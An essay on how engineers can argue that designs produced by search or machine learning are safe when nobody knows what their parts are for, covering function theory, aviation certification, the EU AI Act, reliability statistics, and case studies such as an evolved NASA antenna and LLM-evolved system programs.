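Ruth Millikan developed a more detailed theory in a 1984 book. In this theory, a thing's "proper function" is, roughly, what its ancestors did that led to their being copied. Such accounts also allow for malfunction, because a diseased heart that cannot pump is still supposed to pump. Millikan's paper *In Defense of Proper Functions* notes that the full definition also requires an account of "normal conditions", which are roughly the conditions under which the ancestors performed the function successfully.

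In Daniel Dennett's example, a newly hatched cuckoo pushes the other eggs out of the nest, and it has a good reason to, because it will get more food. The chick does not know the reason, and nobody had to think of it before the behaviour could evolve. Dennett calls such reasons "free-floating rationales".

This seems right. If a search settles on a 200 ms timeout because shorter ones cut off healthy replies and longer ones delay the switch to the backup, those are the reasons the program contains 200 ms. But a safety argument depends on somebody knowing the reasons, and a free-floating rationale is by definition one that can exist without anyone having written it down. Biologists have to discover the function of a trait through research, and they can disagree about it for decades.

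They can also look for a function where there is none. In 1979, Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin argued that many biological traits are by-products, and that evolutionary biologists were too quick to invent a purpose for each one. Their main example was the tapering triangular spaces that appear between rounded arches when a dome rests on them. These spaces are a by-product of putting a dome on arches, but in St Mark's Basilica in Venice, mosaics fill them so well that a visitor might think the builders had wanted the spaces for the mosaics.

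Searched designs also contain by-products. Thompson could hold 68 of the 100 cells fixed without affecting the tone detector, so their settings had no purpose in the final circuit. The small size of the working core may also be a by-product, because the score did not reward using fewer cells. Thompson points out that searches of this type can drift towards designs that most mutations do not harm, and a circuit that uses fewer cells has fewer places where a mutation can do damage.

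On Wright's definition, whether parts A and B of the tank controller have a function depends on their history. Suppose a single edit added both parts along with a better rule for switching the heater, and only the rule raised the score. Then neither part has a function, because both merely came along with the rule. The deletion test still suggests that both are essential.

Now suppose part A arrived with the better rule, which helped by more than the bias hurt, and a later edit added part B and gained 20 points. Part B is in the program because it removes a 2-degree error, so removing that error is its function on Wright's definition. This is true, and the log supports it, but it would make a poor entry in a design rationale because the error exists only while part A does. An engineer who read that part B "corrects the temperature reading" might well keep it when installing the new sensor.

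Robert Cummins defended a different notion of function in 1975. As the Stanford Encyclopedia explains, he took a part's function to be what it contributes to some capacity of the whole system, whatever the part's history. A piston's function, for example, is its contribution to a car's capacity to carry people. This notion is closer to what an engineer needs, because it requires an explanation of how the parts work together, which would show at once that A and B cancel out. But his account doesn't allow for malfunction. It implies that a heart that cannot pump enough blood lacks that function, whereas a safety engineer wants to say that the heart has failed. Allen and Bekoff (1994) argue that biology needs both notions, and the same seems true of engineering. A good rationale explains both why a part is there and how it works. Selection can at most explain why the part is there, so an engineer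 still has to analyse the design to find out how it works.

### Claims that a score can support

Millikan's normal conditions can serve as the missing list of assumptions only if someone can identify them. For Thompson's circuit they would include a case temperature between about 26 and 36 °C, and for some of Layzell's oscillators, a soldering iron plugged in nearby. Countless other things were also true in the laboratory while the search ran, and picking out the ones that matter requires knowing how the circuit works or changing them one by one to see what happens.

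The records of Thompson's search therefore support only the claim that, within about 5 degrees of 31.2 °C and on one corner of one chip, this configuration separated the two test tones better than its competitors did. Thompson had to heat the chip to learn what happened at 43 °C. The engineer's record for the timeout, by contrast, lets readers predict the effect of a slower network without building one.

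Thompson proposed widening the claim by changing the evaluator to run every candidate on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages, and reward only designs that worked on all of them. Thompson warned that this might not succeed, because no experiment can cover every combination of conditions. The evaluator would also test only the conditions that somebody had thought to vary, which would probably not include the soldering iron.

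## The safety case: which steps depend on reasons for the parts

Results like Thompson's, from one corner of one chip at about 31 °C, can still support a safety case if the claim is narrow enough. Engineers build a safety case by splitting a broad claim into narrower ones until a test, a calculation or a proof can support each one. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes how this is traditionally done in aerospace, rail and nuclear power. For example, engineers divide the claim that an aircraft's control system is acceptably safe into claims about its components, the processes behind it and its operating conditions. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that standards and regulations for nuclear energy, medical devices and air-traffic control require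 safety cases.

### A bath controller, claim by claim

Take the heated tank again, and suppose that it is a physiotherapy bath. A search produced the program that keeps the water at 40 °C. Water at 43 °C or above could scald a patient, so the developers write two requirements against that hazard:

- When the sensor reads 42 °C, the program must switch the heater off within 5 seconds.
- If two minutes of heating do not raise the reading, the program must stop heating and sound an alarm, because the sensor has probably stuck.

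Arithmetic supports the first requirement. The sensor is accurate to 0.5 °C, and the heater warms the water by at most 0.01 °C per second, so the water reaches at most 42 + 0.5 + 5 × 0.01 = 42.55 °C. This calculation is about water and heaters, so it would be the same for any program.

The program has about a dozen parts. Part A adds 2 degrees to the reading, and part B later subtracts them. Nobody knows why the program includes part C, which switches the heater on for 10 seconds in every 90 while the reading stays exactly the same.

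| Claim | Support | Does it depend on reasons for the parts? |
|---|---|---|
| The controller is acceptably safe in this clinic | All the claims below | Only through them |
| The developers have found all the serious hazards | Analysis of the bath, the patients and the program | Partly |
| Switching off at 42 °C prevents scalding | Heating rate and sensor accuracy | No |
| The program switches off at 42 °C in the tested conditions | Tests of the whole program | No |
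| It will still do so with a different sensor | An account of how the program uses the reading | Yes |
| Each part serves a requirement or is harmless | Links from parts to requirements, and analysis of the rest | Yes |

The hazard analysis depends partly on the reasons for the parts, because engineers commonly go through a design part by part and ask what would happen if each one failed. They can answer quickly when they know what a part is for. For part C, they would have to work out what it does in every situation the bath might be in, then decide which of those effects matter.

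Most of this safety case therefore holds without a design rationale. Its weak points are the claim about a different sensor and the claim that accounts for every part.

### Traceability in aviation software

Under DO-178C, aviation's main software standard, developers turn the requirements on a system into high-level software requirements, then into low-level ones detailed enough to program from, and then into code. They record trace links between these levels. A reviewer can follow the links down to check that each requirement has code to implement it and tests to verify it, or up from any line of code to find out why it exists.

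The standard requires developers to check this by writing tests from the requirements, running them, and recording which code the tests executed. If some code never ran, they have to find out why. They may have missed a test or a requirement, or the code may be there for a different configuration of the aircraft. If the code serves no requirement, they normally have to remove it.

This routine would probably catch part C. A real sensor's reading varies slightly, so tests based on the two requirements might never produce 90 seconds of identical readings. In that case, part C would show up as code that never ran, and the developers would look for its purpose, find none and delete it.

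Parts A and B are harder to deal with because they run in every test. A reviewer following the links upwards would find a requirement about temperature, but no reason to add 2 degrees and then subtract them. If the reviewer deleted only one of these parts because it was unexplained, the bath's temperature would be wrong. In a neural network, nearly every part takes part in every calculation, so measuring which parts ran would single out very few of them.

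Engineers also make decisions that no higher-level requirement calls for. Suppose one of them makes each spell of heating last at least 30 seconds, to reduce wear on the heater's switch. DO-178C calls this a derived requirement. *Understanding the Overarching Properties* (Holloway, 2019) points out that the name is confusing, because such a requirement comes from a development decision and does not refine a higher-level requirement. The standard has developers record why each derived requirement exists and pass the requirement to the system's safety assessors, who would see that a 30-second minimum conflicts with switching off within 5 seconds.

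A search could put the same 30-second minimum into the program. But no engineer would have decided on it, so nobody would write the derived requirement or alert the assessors. Somebody would first have to read the program and recognise that one of its numbers sets a minimum heating time.

### Intent, correctness and innocuity

DO-178C assumes that developers work from requirements down to code, which fits a searched design badly. In December 2015 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began an effort, with NASA's involvement, to state what an aircraft product must be like without prescribing how anyone builds it. The result was three Overarching Properties, which Michael Holloway of NASA explains in the 2019 memorandum:

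- Intent: the written record of what the product should do is correct and complete.
- Correctness: the product does what the record says, under foreseeable operating conditions.
- Innocuity: any part that the record does not require has no unacceptable impact, meaning none that compromises the safety assessment.

Holloway introduces the three properties with a thought experiment about Quinn, an oracle who is never wrong. If Quinn confirmed that a landing system had all three, an official could approve it without knowing anything about how its makers had built it. By this standard, a design found by search is as acceptable as any other. Holloway adds that the real world has no Quinn, so officials still need insight into how the makers worked. On this view, reasons for the parts matter as evidence that the product has the properties, and other evidence could in principle replace those reasons.

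Holloway gives two reasons for including the third property, innocuity, instead of forbidding parts that nobody requires. Developers often reuse an existing item when they need only some of it, as the Ariane 5 project did with its alignment function. Innocuity also gives extra assurance that derived requirements do no harm.

Part C shows how a program can be correct and still cause harm. Suppose the developers left it in, and the sensor sticks at 40 °C while the heater is off. The safety assessors had judged this fault harmless because they expected the bath to cool. Instead, part C warms the water by up to 0.1 °C every 90 seconds. If the bath loses little heat, the water reaches 43 °C after 30 bursts, or 45 minutes. The program meets both written requirements the whole time, because the reading never reaches 42 °C and no burst lasts two minutes.

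The loss of the design rationale affects innocuity more than the other two properties. Intent concerns the written record, which people can check before any design exists. Testers can check correctness by working through that record item by item. Innocuity concerns the parts left over once the required ones are set aside, so somebody has to know which parts are required. Trace links show this in a hand-designed system, but in a design found by search, any part could be a leftover until somebody shows that it is required.

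Sometimes the question has no clear answer. For example, deleting either part A or part B alone may stop the intended behaviour, while deleting both does not.

Innocuity is sometimes easier to show than intent or correctness. In *From Skepticism to Understanding*, Daw and Holloway list a neural network that monitors the health of an aircraft's battery. Its developers established innocuity but could not fully demonstrate intent or correctness, because they could not show that their data were representative. Innocuity is presumably easier to establish when a wrong output can do little damage, since few impacts would then count as unacceptable.

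### A neural network that steers on the runway

In July 2026 the FAA published the closest thing to an official attempt at the harder case, where a wrong output could destroy the aircraft. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) applies the Overarching Properties to a neural network that helps keep an aircraft on the runway's centre line after touchdown. "DAL A" is the design assurance level for software whose failure could be catastrophic. Most of the team work for GE Aerospace. The system is hypothetical, and the document carries a disclaimer that it is not FAA policy.

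The network takes a camera image, shrunk to 8 × 16 grey pixels, and estimates how far the aircraft is from the centre line and at what angle it is pointing. It has 162 neurons, which is tiny by modern standards. Its makers trained it on 179,327 images from a flight simulator. Training, like search, leaves no reason for any particular number inside the network.

Paul and colleagues do not try to give reasons for the network's parts. They argue that neural networks are black boxes, so engineers cannot always identify a network's parts and trace them to requirements. They treat this as a general fact about neural networks and do not report trying to do this for their own network.

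Instead, they list the ways in which the network's behaviour could contribute to an accident. At the aircraft level, the system might lose steering or steer wrongly. At a lower level, the network might misjudge a slightly distorted image, or produce no output because a filter in front of it has blocked an image unlike its training data. They count any output that could contribute to harm as a failure condition, even if the network is performing as well as expected.

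Every failure condition must then have a requirement against it, either on the component or on equipment downstream. To deal with distorted images, they require the training data to include all known variations that could affect the output, except deliberate attacks. This derived requirement links a hazard to a data set without reference to any neuron.

No requirement on the network can rule out a wrong answer to an ordinary image it has never seen. The safety case relies on redundancy to handle such errors. Three cameras, one on the nose and one on each wing, feed three separate units, each with its own filter and network. The flight management system compares their outputs and must signal a failure when all three disagree for 10 consecutive cycles.

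The argument for innocuity is then a proof by contradiction. Suppose that some neuron could cause unacceptable harm. It could do so only through the network's behaviour. The list of failure conditions would therefore include that behaviour, and a requirement would already guard against it. So no neuron can cause unacceptable harm, whatever it does inside the network.

This lets engineers reason about two output numbers rather than 162 neurons, and the argument would be the same length for a network a thousand times larger. It would also apply to a program found by evolutionary search, because it doesn't depend on what is inside the component.

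However, the proof covers only the failure conditions on the list. Paul and colleagues concede in a footnote that it is hard to prove mathematically that such a list is complete for non-deterministic systems in real-world environments. Their own list is illustrative and omits some conditions. For hardware, the list would also have to cover effects that bypass the official outputs, since some cells in Thompson's circuit influenced their neighbours without a wire between them.

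A more specific weakness of the alarm is that it responds only to disagreement, so it would not go off if all three units agreed on a wrong position. If the units run the same network, they may all make the same mistake, as the two identical units on Ariane 5 did. Darkness could cause this, because it affects all three cameras at once, and the network's average squared error was four to six times as large on night images as in other lighting. Holloway's definition of a safety assessment includes such shared causes of failure, so a full assessment would have to address them, perhaps by using three differently designed networks.

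Downstream protection works best when the system has a safe state to fall back on. For the bath, a mechanical cut-off that disconnects the heater at 42.5 °C would prevent scalding whatever parts A, B and C do, and an engineer can give a reason for every part of the cut-off. An aircraft moving fast along a runway cannot safely switch off its steering. Paul and colleagues rate loss of steering as catastrophic, the same as wrong steering, so an alarm helps only if something else can take over. A pilot might take over, but Paul and colleagues also consider a version of the system that nobody supervises.

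The approach also moves the need for reasons to the flight management system, which Paul and colleagues assume engineers will certify separately, either under existing standards such as DO-178C or with the Overarching Properties. Under DO-178C, the 10-cycle limit would need a recorded reason if it counted as a derived requirement. The paper's main text gives no reason for the limit, although it describes the redundancy as a simple notional example.

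Paul and colleagues list some of the questions that remain open. Nobody yet knows how best to define an abnormal image for the filter, or how to assign a failure probability to a network as engineers do for an ordinary sensor. The study also covers only the structure of the argument, so engineers would still have to gather evidence for each premise before anyone could approve such a system.

### Arguments from the method and from behaviour

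Another option is to give reasons for how a team produced a component. Paterson and colleagues at the University of York describe the best-developed version, AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems). Developers work through six stages: scope, requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Each stage produces a piece of the safety case.

The main example is a car that must recognise stop signs. One safety requirement is that the car detects a stop sign in 95% of the video frames taken within 80 metres of the sign. The developers train many candidate models, and several meet every requirement. They then choose the one with the best balance between missed signs and false alarms, and record the reason in a development log. The log also contains their reasons for the type of model and the training method, but not for any individual number inside the model.

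The developers of the bath controller could keep a similar log. It could explain why they used a search, why the evaluator deducts 10 points per degree, and why they preferred this program to the runner-up, but it would not explain part C.

But AMLAS might have exposed part C in another way. Developers who follow it list the conditions the component will face, such as rain, fog, glare and damaged signs, and then check that their data cover them. The bath's developers would probably have listed a stuck sensor, which is a common fault. If they had added it to the evaluator's simulations and watched the water temperature, part C would have lowered the program's score. This check covers only the conditions that somebody lists. AMLAS also focuses on models that learn from labelled examples before deployment, so its argument templates would need adapting for other searches.

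Lee and colleagues, mostly at Australia's national science agency CSIRO, go further in their 2026 proposal. They reviewed 112 studies and concluded that safety arguments that rely on understanding the components "cannot be fully applied" to modern AI. They see a shift from "design justification to behavioural justification", in which developers argue from what a system does as well as from what they designed it to do. The claims apply only in a stated context, and developers renew the evidence as the system changes. If there is no accepted standard of correct behaviour, developers may argue that the new system is no worse than the old one.

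Much of the case for this shift comes from features of large AI models that a small searched program lacks. Lee and colleagues are mainly concerned with these models, whose abilities developers discover only after training and whose suppliers may update them without notice. The bath program does not change once the clinic has installed it, and it gives the same output for the same inputs. Its developers can also write precise requirements for it. They could therefore keep most of the traditional safety case and use behavioural evidence only where they have no reasons for the parts.

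Behavioural evidence is weakest where knowing the reasons for the parts would have helped most. A year of records might show that the program found by search controls the bath as well as the old thermostat did. But if no sensor stuck during that year, the records would contain no evidence about part C.

### What European law asks developers to write down

The European Union's AI Act legally requires some of these records. Providers of "high-risk" AI systems must prepare technical documentation that contains at least the elements listed in Annex IV. These include the key design choices, with their rationale and assumptions, as well as what the system is designed to optimise for and how relevant its different parameters are.

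The EU amended the Act in July 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) keeps Annex IV as the minimum, but lets small and medium-sized firms, and some slightly larger ones, provide the information on a simplified form. It also postpones the duty. According to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the high-risk rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices, toys and lifts. A system already on the market by the relevant date generally falls under the rules only if its design later changes significantly.

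The rules will not apply directly to the runway system. The guide *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* explains that aviation keeps its own approval system, and that the European Commission must take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes aviation rules about AI safety components. Machinery has moved to a similar arrangement, under which the Commission must add corresponding requirements to machinery law by August 2028.

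The bath controller might fall under the Act if the bath is a medical device that needs an outside assessment. It is less clear whether the program is an AI system. The Act's recitals exclude software that follows rules defined only by people, but a search found this program's rules. If the program is an AI system, its developers could not avoid the Act by describing it as an energy-saving tool. The European Union no longer treats AI that only optimises performance as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

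Developers who used a search would have plenty to write for most of Annex IV. They chose the search method, the evaluator and the final candidate, and can give reasons for all three. They may be able to say more precisely than most engineers what the system optimises, because the evaluator is a program that anyone can read.

It is unclear whether developers owe a rationale for the numbers and rules inside the winning design. Nobody chose them, so they are arguably not "design choices". But Annex IV also covers the relevance of parameters, and an authority might reasonably want to know why a heater program contains part C. Authorities have not had to settle the question because the duty does not yet apply.

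Whichever interpretation prevails, developers can state what they do not know. For the bath, they could write that the search selected the program for its score in simulations with a working, slightly noisy sensor, that parts A and B cancel out, and that part C never ran in the simulations and has no purpose they know of. They should not present a language model's comments as reasons unless they have checked them. An honest entry would be more useful than a confident guess, because a technician who read it before fitting a new sensor would know to check parts A and B and to find out what happens when the reading stops changing.

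## Testing: how much evidence is needed when the design argument is missing

Developers who cannot say what the parts of a program are for can still test the whole program. The number of tests they need depends on how rarely the program may fail.

### What clean tests alone can show

Suppose a tester puts the bath controller through *n* independent trials, chosen at random from the situations it will meet in use, and it passes them all. If its probability of failing any one trial is *p*, the chance of *n* passes in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The tester can reject, with 95% confidence, any value of *p* that makes this chance less than 5%. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives a cutoff of *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 3,000 trials without a failure, for example, the tester can claim with 95% confidence that the controller fails at most once in 1,000 trials on average.

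The same rule applies to hours of operation. Aviation authorities want catastrophic failures of a critical system to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. This demand is reasonable. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that even at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. But demonstrating this rate by testing alone, with 95% confidence, would take about 3 billion failure-free hours, or 340,000 years.

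Other calculations also give impractically long test times. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), consider a system that fails once in a billion ten-hour missions. A tester would wait 1.14 million years on average to see one failure, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once. Littlewood and Strigini imagine an observer who starts with no opinion about a program and watches it run for some time without failing. The observer should give even odds that it will run for as long again without failing, so even odds on a billion failure-free hours require a billion failure-free hours of testing.

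Testing can support more modest claims. British nuclear guidance at the time told assessors never to assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, or occasions on which it has to act. About 30,000 trials without a failure would support that figure. The evidence depends on the number of trials, not the hours of testing, so a system that seldom has to act is easier to test. Butler and Finelli calculated that 16 days of testing could in theory be enough even at their very low failure rate, if the system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second. A flight-control computer, by contrast, handles ten or more inputs a second.

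Computers have also become much faster. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) note in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that developers can now simulate very extensive testing, but that other doubts then matter more, such as whether the software that runs the tests and judges the results is trustworthy. If a simulator ran the bath a million times faster than real time, 3 billion hours of testing would take 125 days. But the 3/*n* bound covers only the conditions that the trials sample. If the simulated sensor always works, none of those hours would reveal that part C heats the water when the reading is stuck.

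A record of failure-free trials also applies only to the version of the program that was tested. Any repair may introduce a new fault, and according to Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper, the only way to rule that out is another long run without failures. Engineers who understand how the parts interact can sometimes argue that a small change doesn't affect the rest of the system, so some of the earlier results still apply. If the clinic reruns the search and installs a new winning program, nobody can make that argument, and the count of failure-free trials restarts at zero.

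Running several programs and taking a majority vote does not avoid the problem. If three programs each fail independently once in a million runs, two or more will fail on the same run only about three times in a trillion. But when John Knight and Nancy Leveson gave a million inputs to 27 separately written versions of one program, the versions failed together far more often than independence predicts. Programs found by three searches that use the same evaluator would probably have weaknesses in common too, because the evaluator would miss the same kinds of faults in each.

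### The value of a reason to expect no faults

Testers rarely start with no opinion, and a good design argument can greatly reduce the testing they need. Let *q* be the probability, before any tests, that the program has no fault that could make it fail dangerously. If it does have a fault, let *p* again be its chance of failing on each trial. A fault-free program passes *n* trials for certain and a faulty one passes them with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. By Bayes' rule, the probability of failure on the next trial after *n* clean ones is

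(1 − *q*) × *p* × (1 − *p*)ⁿ / [*q* + (1 − *q*) × (1 − *p*)ⁿ]

Nobody knows *p*, but an assessor can use whichever value gives the worst result. If *p* is close to 1, the tests would almost certainly have exposed the fault, and if it is close to 0, the fault hardly matters. The worst value lies in between, and for 10,000 clean trials it is about 1 in 10,000 when *q* is 0.9 and about 1 in 5,000 when *q* is 0.1. Faults can cause failures even less often than this. In data on some large systems that Littlewood and Strigini cite, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running.

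Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, prove that this shortcut is safe. An assessor may be unsure about *p* in some complicated way, but for a given *q* no spread of beliefs leads to a worse prediction than the single worst value. With 10,000 clean trials, the formula gives these results:

| *q* before testing | Worst-case chance of failing the next trial | Worst-case chance of passing the next 10,000 trials |
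|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.000004 | 97% |
| 0.5 | 0.00003 | 83% |
| 0.1 | 0.00011 | 48% |

The same tests therefore support a claim about 28 times as strong when *q* is 0.9 as when it is 0.1. The worst-case figure is inversely proportional to the number of trials, so a tester who starts at 0.1 would need about 280,000 clean trials to match the claim these tests support at 0.9.

The difference matters even more over a long service life. A fault-free program never fails, so the chance of running for any length of time without failure is at least *q*. Test results give weaker support to predictions that extend further beyond the number of trials. The worst-case chance of getting through the next million trials without failure is about 90% for the first program in the table and 11% for the last. Strigini and Povyakalo add that a claim of fault-freeness carries over to any new use with the same range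 of inputs and the same required responses. A measured failure rate doesn't carry over in this way because it depends on how often each input comes up.

This method is called conservative Bayesian inference. According to *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), it takes the most pessimistic result across every set of prior beliefs that fits what the assessor has specified. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) worked on an early case in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*. Salako and Muhammad (2025) give a general solution in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, which also covers tests with some failures. They caution that the worst-case beliefs for one question may not be the worst for another, so an assessor has to redo the calculation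 for each claim. The formula also assumes that the trials are independent, and they report that even small departures from independence can change the result significantly.

Justifying *q* is the hard part. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) argue that good engineering practice is evidence that the program may have no faults at all, rather than direct evidence for any particular failure rate above zero. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, 2014) proposes an experimental test of a theory that certification works this way. In this theory, standards provide confidence that the software has no faults, and that confidence supports a cautious prediction.

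A design rationale can support a high *q*. A reviewer who confirms the engineer's limits on the timeout has reason to think 200 ms is right on every request, including untested ones. If a search selected the timeout, the assessor needs other support for a high *q*, such as a proof.

Still, having a rationale doesn't justify a probability of 0.9. The Ariane engineers would presumably have given a high figure for their unprotected variables. Strigini and Povyakalo suggest using a team's record with similar products, and Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper shows how much confidence such a record can support. If an observer starts with no opinion and sees *n* successes in *n* projects, the chance that the next one succeeds is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), so it takes eight successes in a row to reach 0.9. Even this is probably too generous, because projects differ and the earlier products may have had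 undetected faults.

A search method could reach a high *q* in the same way. If it had produced eight similar programs and years of use had revealed no fault in any of them, the calculation would be the same, even though nobody could explain the code.

### Why the winning score is too high

By the time a search ends, the evaluator has run many tests. The winning design's results in those tests do not count toward the *n* clean trials, because the search used them to choose that design.

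Suppose that a search produces 1,000 candidates for the bath controller, all with a true merit of 90 points. Chance variation in the simulated sensor noise shifts each measured score, with a standard deviation of 2 points. If the shifts follow the usual bell curve, about one score in 1,450 is more than 6.4 points (3.2 standard deviations) above the true merit, so there is roughly an even chance that the best of the 1,000 scores is that high. The winner typically scores about 96.4, but it would score about 90 on fresh simulations.

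If the candidates really differ, some of the winner's lead is real. But if their true merits and the measurement error both have a standard deviation of 2 points, the winning score is still too high by about 4.6 points on average, or 2.3 standard deviations of the error.

Selection also invalidates the 3/*n* rule. Suppose a search evaluates 1,000 candidates, each with a true failure rate of 5 in 1,000, and gives each one its own 1,000 random trials. The chance that a candidate passes every trial is 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.7%, so around seven candidates will have a perfect record, and the search delivers one of them. A tester who applies the rule to that candidate's record would claim a failure rate of at most 3 in 1,000, when the true rate is 5 in 1,000. Almost every repetition of this search would produce the same mistake.

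The remedy is to test the winner again on trials that had no influence on the search. The 3/*n* rule then works as before. But it stops working if the team sees a failure, returns to the search and uses the same trials to approve the next winner, because those trials have now influenced which design is chosen.

Besides producing lucky candidates, a real search can overfit its programs to the evaluator's particular cases, as some of the programming-contest searches did. Fresh trials from the same simulator can expose this overfitting, but they can't expose a program that has adapted to a mistake in the simulator.

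### Hidden weaknesses in 30 evolved programs

In *AICHILLES*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how well programs with winning scores work on other inputs. They took five tasks from the management of large computer systems, such as scheduling database transactions and placing language models on graphics processors (GPUs). For each task, they ran three systems for LLM-driven program evolution with two language models and kept the highest-scoring program from each combination, which gave 30 programs. Each task also had a program written by people, from which the search had started.

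The tool AIChilles looks for valid inputs on which the evolved program does worse than the original, so it needs no list of correct answers. It first extracts the input settings from the evaluator's code, and a language model works out which combinations are valid. Separate AI agents then search for four kinds of weakness. They favour inputs that make the program run its lines in a new pattern, to avoid repeatedly finding the same fault.

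AIChilles found 49 distinct weaknesses:

- 25 in which the evolved program took much longer to run
- 11 in which it used much more memory
- 7 in which it crashed or returned an invalid result
- 6 in which it returned a worse solution

Ordinary testing would have missed many of these. Zhou and colleagues gave four other methods the same six hours, including random inputs and a single AI agent with one long prompt. None found a case where the solution was worse, because such cases tend to require a particular combination of settings.

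One of the crashes came from an assumption that nobody had written down. Some large language models consist of many specialised sub-networks called experts. A load balancer makes extra copies (replicas) of the busiest experts and spreads them over the GPUs. The original program assigns one replica at a time and finds the most overloaded expert again after each one. The evolved program saves time by working in batches of 20. It ranks the experts once, lists the top 20 and fills 20 places from the list.

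With 8 experts and 288 replicas, the list has only 8 entries. The program still has 20 places to fill, so it reads past the end of the list and crashes. The code limits the length of the list to the number of experts, but it doesn't limit the number of places to match. A design rationale for the batches could have said that a batch must never be larger than the number of experts. An engineer might have forgotten to write that down too, but a reviewer who asked why the batch size was 20 would have had a fair chance of finding it.

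Adding replicas in batches can also worsen the load balance, because each new replica changes the load, and an expert near the top of the list at the start of a batch may no longer need another copy by the end. The original transaction scheduler considers a small, fixed number of transactions for each position in the schedule. One evolved version runs several kinds of search in turn and stores every partial schedule it has examined, so its running time and memory use rise steeply as the number of transactions grows.

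Zhou and colleagues then tried to prevent the weaknesses, using one of the evolution systems and one language model. Warning the model about all four kinds in its prompt was not enough, and every kind still appeared in at least one of the five resulting programs. Next they ran AIChilles on each candidate during the search, gave a penalty of 100 points for any weakness, and told the model what had gone wrong. AIChilles found no weaknesses in the final programs, but most of the gains over the human originals shrank:

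| Task | Gain without the checks | Gain with the checks |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduling transactions | 49% | 3.9% |
| Placing models on GPUs | 19% | 0% |
| Balancing experts | 12% | 21% |
| Reordering data for a language model | 5.5% | 2.9% |
| Sending data between clouds | None | None |

The load balancer's gain grew, so robustness does not always reduce performance. But search results vary from run to run, so some of that increase may be luck.

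The value of the lost gains depends on the operating conditions. A company that schedules only small batches of transactions could reasonably keep the faster schedule and the 49%. It would then have to state the maximum batch size in its safety case, and it would know to do so only because somebody had looked for the weakness.

These results are limited evidence about search. Only seven of the weaknesses are crashes or invalid results, and the others would be safety problems only where a late or poor answer is dangerous. Zhou and colleagues also did not run the same tests on equally ambitious rewrites by human engineers, who might well have introduced similar faults while trying to beat a simple program. And AIChilles cannot detect a fault that the evolved program shares with the original. Once it runs inside the search, it is part of the evaluator, so passing its checks is weaker evidence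 for the final programs than for programs developed without it.

The study gives an assessor a starting point for choosing *q* for the next program of this kind. Up to 7 of the 30 programs crashed or gave invalid results on valid inputs, and AIChilles may have missed other faults. The record is considerably worse if the specification also limits running time and memory. This record would not support a *q* of 0.9 without further evidence.

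### An antenna that passed on measurements

NASA accepted a design found by search after much less testing than you would expect from the billion-hour figures. The three satellites in its Space Technology 5 mission measured how solar activity affects the Earth's magnetosphere. Each was only about half a metre across and needed a small radio antenna. A contractor designed one antenna by conventional methods, and a team at NASA's Ames Research Center evolved another.

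*Evolutionary Design of an X-Band Antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission* (Lohn, Linden and colleagues, 2003) lists the key requirements in a small table. The antenna had to weigh less than 165 grams and fit in a cylinder about 15 cm high and wide. At angles between 40 and 80 degrees from its axis, its signal had to be at least as strong as that of an ideal antenna radiating equally in all directions. The requirements also limited how much of the signal it could reflect back down the cable, with separate limits for the sending and receiving frequencies.

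The search bent and joined wires at random, and a standard electromagnetic simulator scored each shape. The team made the scoring deliberately pessimistic in one of its two search programs. That program scored each antenna several times with slightly altered joint angles and wire thicknesses, to imitate manufacturing errors, and kept the worst score. It also aimed for half a decibel more than the required signal strength, in case the simulator was wrong. The resulting antenna had what Lohn and colleagues call an "unusual organic-looking structure", which expert designers would probably not have produced.

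Engineers then built the antenna and measured it in an anechoic chamber, a room whose walls absorb radio waves. The signal strength met the requirements, but the reflections were slightly over the limits. The team blamed this on a mismatch in the test equipment and expected to correct it.

While the antenna was in flight qualification, the tests a part must pass before launch, NASA changed the satellites' orbit. The new orbit also required a signal at angles closer to the antenna's axis. According to Linden, Hornby and colleagues, the evolved antenna could not provide this because the symmetry of its four identical arms cancels the signal along the axis. They changed the evaluator, restricted the search to a single unbranched arm, and had a new design and prototype within a month. Measurements in the chamber confirmed that the prototype met the revised requirements.

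The satellites reached space on 22 March 2006. *Computer-Automated Evolution of an X-Band Antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission* (Hornby, Lohn and Linden, 2011) describes the antenna as the first computer-evolved hardware in space. Each satellite had two antenna positions and, according to NASA's *Evolved Antenna*, carried one evolved antenna. The contractor's design also flew. In ground tests on a model of the satellite, two of the contractor's antennas reached 38% efficiency, one contractor antenna paired with one evolved antenna reached 80%, and two evolved antennas reached 93%.

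Nobody needed to know what each bend in the wire was for, partly because the antenna is a passive part. It has no program, memory or power supply of its own, so its response to a signal does not depend on what happened earlier. Its signal strength also changes gradually with angle, so measurements every few degrees cover the angles in between. Littlewood and Strigini point out that software lacks this continuity. The evolved load balancer, for example, can fill a batch of 20 places with 20 experts but crashes with 19.

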